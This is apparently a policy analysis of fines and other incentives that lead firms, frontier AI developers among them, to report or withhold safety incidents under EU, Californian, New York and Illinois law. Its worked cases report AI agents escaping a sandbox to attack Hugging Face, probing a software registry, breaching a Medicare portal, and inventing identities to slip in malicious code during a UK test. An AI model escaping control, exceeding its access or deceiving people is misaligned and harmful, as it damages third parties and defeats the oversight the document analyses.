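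Cruise lost far more than its fines. In 2024 it paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge and $1.5 million to NHTSA for omitting from its crash reports that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California had suspended its permits for driverless cars in October 2023, three weeks after the crash, partly because officials concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its parent company, GM, reported a $478 million restructuring cost associated with the suspension of the business, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). That is about 240 times the two fines combined. The crash would have cost Cruise something even if it had reported everything, so only part of the loss resulted from withholding information.

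### Prison for failing to report

American consumer product law gives companies 24 hours to report a dangerous defect. Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, sold dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. Prosecutors said its American executives knew of the problem in 2012 and kept selling the machines for at least six months without reporting it. The 2013 recall covered about 2.5 million machines, which had been linked to more than 450 fires by 2016.

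In 2016 Gree paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million, the legal maximum at the time. In 2021 it agreed to pay a total of $91 million in the first criminal case the Justice Department brought against a company under this law. A jury then convicted two executives, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, of failing to report, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

A company cannot serve a prison sentence for its managers, but the first corporate prosecution came almost half a century after Congress passed the law in 1972. A manager who looked at that record in 2012 would have put the chance of prison near zero. The Gree sentences may raise that estimate, although it is too early to see any effect, and the estimate will not stay high for long unless prosecutors bring more cases.

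### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

In 1995 EPA adopted a permanent Audit Policy, under which a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. EPA may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The company must come forward before the government would probably have found the violation. By April 1996 EPA had settled 13 of 53 companies' cases and waived all penalties in 12 of those 13, according to EPA's *Audit Policy Update* (1996). One company had unsafely stored 65 large capacitors containing toxic PCBs. It disposed of them properly, and EPA reduced its penalty from $15,000 to zero.

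Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators inspected facilities less after those facilities reported their own violations. The facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved. It would have been a mistake if firms had confessed to small violations to draw attention away from large ones.

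The result comes from firms that chose to confess, and a firm that is already improving may be more willing to confess. Toffel and Short tried to allow for this by comparing similar facilities but could not observe every difference in management. In an earlier paper, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, as the self-reporting model predicts.

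Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies confessed to were mostly minor, often failures of record-keeping or reporting. The Audit Policy therefore shows that discounts can lead companies to disclose violations when they lose little by admitting them. Like the 1991 amnesty, it gives much weaker evidence about whether companies would disclose a secret if doing so meant losing a product.

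Aviation rules go further and protect the person who reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems and promised leniency, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing them, and the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

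Regulators would struggle to get that much information by threatening pilots, because nobody else notices many of their mistakes. But the number of reports cannot measure how safe flying is, because it rises both when mistakes become more common and when people become more willing to admit them. The protection also works better for individuals who have made honest errors than for firms with a commercial reason to stay silent. In 2021 Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million after admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, despite four decades of no-blame reporting.

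### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies listed on American stock markets have to report events that would be material to an investor. Chincholikar and Chawla measured how many AI incidents reach investors this way. They matched 307 incidents with 21 listed companies, using 2019 to 2026 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

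Companies specifically disclosed four of the 307 incidents in their filings. In three more cases they mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation, bringing the total to seven, or 2.3%. For 278 others they gave only general warnings about the type of technology or harm, and most of those warnings matched just one of the two. Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing relevant for the remaining 22. To check the search, they read every filing in full for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures. The three cases involving a lawsuit or investigation are less certain, because a second reader classified all of them differently.

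These figures do not show illegal concealment. No American rule required companies to report AI incidents as such during the period, and the sample came from a database of incidents that were already public. Companies may have discussed some of them on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study did not cover. Many were probably too small to matter to shareholders.

The study is more useful as evidence about duties that depend on materiality. Most of the incidents that companies did disclose had affected their accounts or gone to court. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges after closing its algorithm-assisted home-buying business, and GM reported the Cruise restructuring. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or the 57 errors by generative AI, appeared in a filing. Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed none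 of its 86 incidents in the sample.

Severity made no clear difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but there were too few disclosures to tell whether severity matters. The test could have reliably detected a difference only if companies had disclosed at least about 13% of the severe incidents.

Whether information is material therefore depends on whose decision it would affect. An incident that costs Alphabet $10 million may be irrelevant to a shareholder but very important to a safety official, so a duty to inform a safety regulator should not use the investor's test. For investors, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the SEC define material AI incidents with examples such as systematic model failures and major outages. Such a list would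 leave companies less room to decide that an incident was immaterial.

### How the cases came to light

The programmes differed both in how easily outsiders could notice silence and in what silence cost:

| Case | How the silence came to light | What the firm or person paid | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The public registry showed it | Nothing by 2020 | 41% of trials reported on time |
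| Chemical amnesty, 1991 | Companies confessed | $6,000 or $15,000 a study, up to $1 million | Thousands of studies surrendered |
| DuPont | A lawsuit, after 20 years | $10.25 million | 176 more studies surrendered in 2006 |
| General Motors | Fatal crashes and lawsuits | $35 million, then $900 million | Record recalls in 2014 |
| Gree | Fires | $91 million and prison terms | Too early to tell |
| Aviation | Pilots and others confessed | Usually nothing | More than two million reports |

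None of these cases combined a high chance of detection with a large penalty that firms expected to pay. Trial sponsors were easy to catch and paid nothing, while DuPont and GM stayed silent for a decade or more and then paid sums that were small for companies of their size. The cases therefore do not test the policy that the deterrence condition recommends. They do show that firms leave a great deal undisclosed under weaker versions of it, and that when firms can confess at a low, certain cost, they disclose information that would not cost them much to reveal.

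Most of the enforcement cases also began with injuries, fires or contaminated water, after which lawyers and investigators obtained the firm's documents. Withheld information that hurt nobody is much less likely to appear in the record. In 1991 an official reviewing DuPont's section 8(e) record on PFOA would have seen no breach. Judging penalties by known cases therefore means judging them only by firms that were found out.

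This selection problem makes enforcement statistics hard to interpret. Suppose a regulator catches ten firms withholding information one year and five the next, after raising its fines. If it caught 20% of the firms withholding information in both years, their number fell from 50 to 25. If firms became better at hiding and the share caught fell from 20% to 10%, the number stayed at 50.

Two independent sources of detection allow a rough estimate of how many results are withheld. Suppose that audits uncover 20 withheld results, whistleblowers report 15, and three results are on both lists. The whistleblowers then reported three of the 20 results that the auditors found, or 15%. If they reported the same share of all withheld results, the total is 100, of which 68 are still hidden. The estimate will be too low if neither source can detect some results, such as a test that only three people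 know about and that never entered the company's records.

Random audits avoid this problem if the auditors can find whatever is there, but they need large samples. Chincholikar and Chawla checked 40 incidents and found no mistakes, which ruled out only error rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence. A regulator that audited 40 randomly chosen models and found nothing withheld would face the same limit. It would need about 300 clean audits to show that fewer than 1% of developers' models had a withheld result. Few regulators will ever have that many frontier models to examine, so they would do better to sample individual test records, of which each developer has thousands.

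## Penalties that now apply to frontier AI developers

Frontier developers have faced penalties for withholding safety information in California since 1 January 2026 and in the EU since 2 August 2026. New York and Illinois will add theirs on 1 January 2027. The four laws require similar things, but the EU's maximum fine for a large developer is hundreds of times that of any of the three states. The fines matter only if the developer had a duty to report, which depends on how each law defines an incident.

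### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible ways of correcting them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

An incident is serious if the failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

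- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four categories describe harm that has already happened. If a model escaped from a test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, before it reached anyone else's computers, a safety official would want to know. But the developer would probably have no duty to report the escape, so the Commission could not fine it for staying silent. The fundamental-rights category is the widest, because it could cover an incident in which a model read strangers' personal data.

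In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU AI Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI informed the AI Office. A developer whose model causes less damage could conclude that it has no duty to report, and that developer would hold most of the evidence.

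Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice does for the developers that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign. To fine a non-signatory for reporting late, the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue", which leaves more room for argument.

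### EU requests for information and access to models

The Commission can fill some of these gaps by requesting information, which it can do even when there has been no incident. Under Article 91 it can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model. The AI Office's first requests, in August 2026, covered safety, security and outside evaluation.

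*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out the access to a model that officials may request. This includes the source code, the model weights, the systems that host the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Officials can also make the company switch off logging of their activity, which could otherwise let the developer watch the evaluation and learn which weaknesses they suspected.

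The developer must ensure that technical limits do not seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can specify the speed and capacity of the connection in advance, so a developer that provides a very slow connection may have refused access. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, and the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months.

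In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health or safety. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market, which for some developers would be a bigger threat than the fine. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, earns about €13.7 million a day there. In 44 days off the market, it would lose about €600 million in sales, as much as its maximum fine.

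### How the EU sets its fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access for an evaluation. Failing to report an incident falls under the first of these. In every case the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it does not have to prove harm.

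All four grounds for fines under Article 101 of the AI Act have the same ceiling, the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million. This is a better design than EU competition law, where the ceiling for withholding is so much lower that a company benefits from handing over evidence of a cartel only if the chance of discovery is at least 91%. Under the AI Act, that threshold would be 50% if the Commission fined the original breach and the withholding separately at 3% each.

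National authorities, which supervise most AI systems but not the general-purpose models behind them, work under Article 99. It keeps the older pattern, in which a company risks a smaller fine for giving them false or incomplete answers (up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million) than for most breaches of the rules themselves (3% or €15 million). The same calculation gives a threshold of 75%. The ceiling is the higher of the two figures, except for small firms and start-ups, where it is the lower, so a start-up with no turnover appears to have a ceiling of zero. Article 101 has no such exception.

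Article 99 is more favorable than Article 101 to companies that report their own breaches. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments made under a code of practice, but does not mention self-reporting. The July regulation adds no discount for it. The Commission could still reduce the fine, as it did by 30% for cooperation in the Eurofield case, but a developer deciding whether to report a breach has no published figure to rely on.

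Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments" but sets no rate for them. The Commission may therefore be unable to impose a daily penalty on a developer that ignores a request, although a longer refusal can increase the final fine.

Under the regulation, the Commission must normally impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day that continuing conduct ends. Any investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. A false answer seems to be a single act, so a developer that avoided suspicion for five years could no longer be fined for it. An unreported incident is harder to classify. If the breach continues until the developer reports the incident, the period does not begin until then. If the breach happens once, when the report falls due, the Commission could not fine a company that stayed silent for 20 years, as DuPont did over PFOA.

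Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply must be complete and not misleading, and may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, so a developer that appeals risks a larger one.

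### California's two attempts

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier developers with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, defined as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of a model's controls would have counted, even if nobody was hurt.

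The penalty based on training cost, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that hid a theft of model weights would have broken the law immediately, but to obtain this larger penalty the state would have had to show that the theft had led to harm or was about to.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reverses this arrangement. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for any failure to report a critical safety incident, with no separate requirement to prove harm. But the law recognises only four kinds of incident:

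- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition therefore brings back the requirement to prove harm. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer has no duty to tell the state until somebody is hurt and the developer finds out. By then, officials have lost months they could have used to warn others or prepare for an attack.

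The fourth kind is the only one that does not require harm. It excludes deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it, but covers a model that evades monitoring during ordinary work inside the company. Even then, the developer first has to judge whether the behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final text is inconsistent about the theft of model weights. The whistleblower section counts it as a critical safety incident even if the only harm is property damage, but the reporting section does not. An employee responsible for that risk therefore has legal protection, but the company has no duty to report the theft.

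A narrow definition can be defended because developers have little to report, officials receive few false alarms, and it is fairly easy to tell whether someone died or was injured. SB 1047's test of increased risk would have caused more disputes. But the law could have covered the theft of weights without such disputes, because a developer that discovers a theft knows it has happened.

### Alarming test results

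Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, either quarterly or on "another reasonable schedule" it chooses. These requirements cover findings such as a test showing that a model could help build a biological weapon, which the law does not count as a critical safety incident.

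If a developer leaves an alarming result out of these documents, the attorney general can argue that the document did not comply with the law or that the developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could use this defence by arguing that its staff honestly considered the test that produced the result flawed, but an honest belief is not enough if it was careless.

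These duties depend on the developer having carried out an assessment. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it lets them decide what the framework contains. A developer can therefore avoid an awkward result by promising fewer tests.

### Who can be fined under the state laws

All frontier developers in California have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

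Suppose a developer has raised $10 billion, earned $300 million in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027. If it hides an incident in 2027, it breaks the law in all three states, but none of their main penalty clauses applies, because its 2026 revenue was below the threshold. The gap comes when a new developer may be spending heavily and have the least experience with safety. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for the same developer would be at least €15 million.

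For large developers, the main weakness of the penalties is that they are too small. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a $1 million penalty makes disclosure worthwhile only if disclosing costs the developer $250,000 or less. California lowers this cost by exempting incident reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. But officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Considering the fine alone, a developer that expects disclosure to lead to an investigation or delay a release would still be better off staying silent.

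The state also has to go to court, where only the attorney general can bring the case and the judge sets the penalty based on the severity of the violation. The law does not specify how to count violations. A developer that fails to report one incident for a year might be penalized for one violation, or for more if a court also counted each misleading quarterly summary.

### New York's smaller penalties

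New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That version's definition of a safety incident included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and a final version followed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq (2026).

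The final version of New York's RAISE Act copies California's four kinds of incident and reduces the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

The lower penalties attracted attention, but the narrower definition of what must be reported probably matters more. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a $10 million penalty makes disclosure worthwhile only when disclosing costs $2.5 million or less, and disclosing something that would delay a major model costs more than that. A theft of weights that has hurt nobody was reportable under the first version but is not reportable now, whatever the size of the penalty.

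The amendment also changed which companies the law treats as large, replacing a definition based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original penalty clause would have covered a developer that spends heavily on computing but sells little, but the present one does not.

New York's deadline is stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting either when they determine that one has occurred or when they learn facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer might argue that it can wait until it has made a determination. Illinois kept only the reasonable-belief test, which removes that argument.

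The New York law also has a daily penalty, but it applies to ownership filings rather than to hidden incidents. Large developers must file a statement that identifies their owners, offices and contacts. A developer that fails to file it, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day after a hearing. This is close to the small late fee that suits routine filings, and it comes to $365,000 over a full year.

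To prepare for enforcement, New York has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety frameworks. If the centre tests models itself, it could find dangerous capabilities that developers left out of their reports, at least in models it can access.

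New York lawmakers have already proposed much larger penalties. Their bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the news site PYMNTS. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer up to $90 million. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would close much of the gap for companies with little revenue. A senior officer would have to certify filings.

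A developer that hid an incident for a year and owed the full daily rate would pay $365 million for a first violation. At a 20% chance of discovery, disclosure would be worthwhile even if it cost the developer up to about $91 million, compared with $250,000 under the present law. But a penalty that grows this fast also discourages late confessions, so the bill would work better with a much lower rate for developers that report voluntarily.

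### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. It was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's incident definition and maximum penalties match New York's, and the law also charges $1,000 a day for a missing registration. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year.

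The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The auditor can therefore compare a published risk summary with the assessment behind it, which no official in California or New York has a clear right to do. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

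The audit should raise the chance that a withheld test result comes to light, but several features weaken it:

- The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, public reports and risk summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so auditors will examine it only indirectly, by checking whether the developer follows the incident procedures in its own framework.
- The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which protects trade secrets but makes findings harder to prove later.
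- The law entitles officials to a redacted copy of the report, not the full one.
- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may not rehire one that finds too much.

Suitable auditors may also be scarce. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety specialists may lack audit experience or independence.

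A developer might also skip the audit. The law penalizes this by up to $1 million the first time but gives no express power to compel the audit. If the state is 95% likely to notice and impose the maximum, skipping costs $950,000 on average, and a developer that cared only about the fine would skip any audit that cost more than that. For later violations the figure rises to $2.85 million. Bad publicity would also discourage skipping, and a large developer would probably not want to be the only one without an audit.

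### Duties without penalties

The survey of twenty middle-power jurisdictions found that many countries require AI incidents to be reported but set no penalty for failing to report them. Small frontier developers in the three American states are in much the same position. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review process for new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins, so a developer that does not take part has not breached a disclosure duty.

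A duty to disclose can have some effect even without a penalty, as the American experience with posting drug trial results suggests, and it gives whistleblowers and journalists a rule to point to. But posting trial results usually cost the sponsors little, while an AI developer may lose months of sales by reporting a dangerous capability.

India has deliberately separated reporting from punishment, but this removes only one reason for companies to withhold information. Disclosure could still lose them customers or delay a release, so the approach should work best for minor failures and honest mistakes, as no-blame reporting does in aviation. It would be stronger if India kept a penalty for hiding serious incidents and promised not to use companies' reports against them.

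### What developers have supported

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic asked California's legislators to allow enforcement before harm occurred only in a few cases, including failure to publish a safety plan, misleading statements about the plan, and imminent catastrophic risks. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, and both companies supported the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald.

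Anthropic's 2024 position would have allowed penalties for lying about safety even if no harm resulted, while protecting developers from lawsuits over how they judged a danger. That is a reasonable line, because officials can check a false statement more easily than a safety judgement. The companies' support for the later laws is weaker evidence that they would accept an effective penalty. A company with billions of dollars in revenue has little to fear from a $1 million fine, and uniform, light rules may suit it better than unpredictable ones. Their support for the Illinois audits is stronger evidence, because the audits will cost money every year and give outsiders access to internal records.

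### The four laws compared

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who imposes the penalty | Fault | Proof of harm | Maximum | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: report a serious incident | Death or other serious harm | Without undue delay | European Commission | Intent or negligence | Only to show that the incident was serious | Higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million | By gravity, duration and code commitments |
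| EU: answer requests and give access to models | Commission request | Set case by case | European Commission | Intent or negligence | No | Higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million | Same factors |
| EU: answer national authorities accurately | Authority's request | Set case by case | National authorities | Affects the amount | No | Higher of 1% of turnover and €7.5 million | Lower ceiling for small firms; self-reporting counts |
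| California: report a critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Court, in a case brought by the attorney general | None stated | For three of the four kinds | $1 million per violation | By severity |
| New York and Illinois: report a critical safety incident | Reasonable belief (New York also allows a determination) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Court, in a case brought by the attorney general | None stated | For three of the four kinds | $1 million, then $3 million | By severity |
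| All three states: publish or submit risk summaries | Release of a model; internal-use assessments | At release; usually every three months | Court, in a case brought by the attorney general | None stated, but good faith can excuse a false statement | No | Same as for incidents | By severity |
| New York and Illinois: register | Operating a frontier model in the state | 1 January 2027, then periodic renewal | State agency, after a hearing | None stated | No | $1,000 a day | None stated |

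A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that hides an incident covered by all four laws risks up to €600 million in the EU and $1 million in each of the three states. The EU accounts for more than 99% of that total. A developer that stays out of the EU market risks only $3 million for a first violation. If the chance of discovery is 20%, disclosure is worthwhile for that developer if it costs up to $750,000.

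## Withheld incidents and capability findings: worked cases

AI agents began to reach other organisations' systems in 2026, before most of these penalties applied, so the year's incidents illustrate the duties to report better than the fines. The four cases below involved OpenAI's agents, although Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. In each case it matters whether a duty to report applied, whether OpenAI met it, whether anyone could show harm, and what penalties OpenAI could have faced for staying silent.

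### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and described it publicly on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against the company in November.

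OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company had a duty to report serious incidents in July, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching that duty until 2 August. The victim had also published its own account of the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Its report is therefore weak evidence that fines work.

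Harm was hard to establish at first. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. A developer that waited for an answer before reporting could have delayed its report by weeks.

OpenAI is based in California, but the state had no right to a report because the attack fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, as KQED explained.

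Hugging Face had the staff and records to spot an intruder. If that made the chance of discovery 90%, a penalty of one-ninth of the cost of disclosure would have been enough to deter withholding. A €15 million penalty would then make a developer report an incident that would cost it up to €135 million to disclose.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The spokesperson added that the company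 had filed no formal report.

Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the outlet acknowledges that the AI Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be. In either version of events, nobody has shown any of the four kinds of harm the Act covers. A failed break-in at a registry that many programmers depend on would interest a safety official, but it probably isn't a serious incident in law. OpenAI may therefore have complied with its duty without filing anything.

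Sources conflict over whether OpenAI reported a second incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae. In early September, Infobae linked the wiki to an incident report that the Commission had confirmed receiving from OpenAI. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also took that report to be about the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident.

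Euractiv is probably right. The earlier accounts rely on remarks by the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, on 7 September. In the words Infobae quotes, he confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report but did not name the incident or give a date. He may well have meant the report on Hugging Face. Euractiv's account came eleven days later and distinguishes between the two incidents.

Hennis's point about the legal threshold is useful even if he was wrong about the filing. Nobody died because of the wiki activity, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified serious property damage or a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report this incident either.

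Doubt about whether an incident must be reported greatly reduces the penalty that a developer expects for withholding it. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion thinks there is a 10% chance that the Commission could prove an incident was serious. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the developer expects to pay a twentieth of the maximum, as General Electric did, the fine would be €30 million. Its expected penalty if the incident is discovered is therefore €3 million. At a 50% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is €1.5 million, so reporting is worthwhile only if it costs that much or less.

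The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the Commission another way to learn about such incidents. When its signatories, including OpenAI, reassess their safety frameworks, they must consider "near misses", a category that Hennis notes is missing from the Act. They therefore need some record of incidents below the reporting threshold, and the Commission can ask for it. The Commission could fine a developer that gave a false reply up to 3% of turnover, without having to prove that the incident was serious.

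The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason to withhold a report, although reporting can still lead to an investigation.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into Australian government websites, including a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached private files containing general Medicare data but no personal information. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary compiled from other news reports, OpenAI detected the breach in August. It told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox, about a week after Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

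HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. According to Information Age, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident was unacceptable but its direct effects were minor. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. OpenAI faced no penalty for late notice, so it had only its reputation and its relations with the government to consider.

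Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. The government plans to publish details of its AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them to parliament in 2027.

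A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have covered only part of the delay, because OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach. The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct, which would punish developers that did not take reasonable steps. But prosecutors would need to show some harm, and the harm in this case was minor.

Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare payments, also caused some of the delay by taking four days to investigate the breach and report it to Australia's cyber intelligence agency. A law that penalizes companies for late reports should also specify which agency should receive them.

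### Other late disclosures

Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that developers have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In July KQED could name only two developers that had disclosed such failures, OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that the others' silence did not mean they had none. On 6 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline.

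Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Even if all these allegations are true, SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody seems to have been hurt.

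Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the known incidents are only those that were disclosed, so they cannot show how common such behaviour is. Tests run by governments avoid this problem because developers cannot withhold the results. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models with internet access deliberately switched on. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and in one case invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

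A regulator could use such a rate to judge whether a developer's silence is plausible. At 8%, a developer that did 1,000 similar runs would expect unsanctioned actions in about 80 of them. If it reported none, the regulator would have good reason to ask for its records. But the regulator could not base a fine on the comparison, since the developer's tasks and safeguards may have been very different.

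On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. Voluntary disclosure can inform the public sooner than a confidential report, but the company chooses what to include, and officials may not receive the details they need. A company's public statements about safety can also create legal risks, as OpenAI found in California.

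### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, which the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

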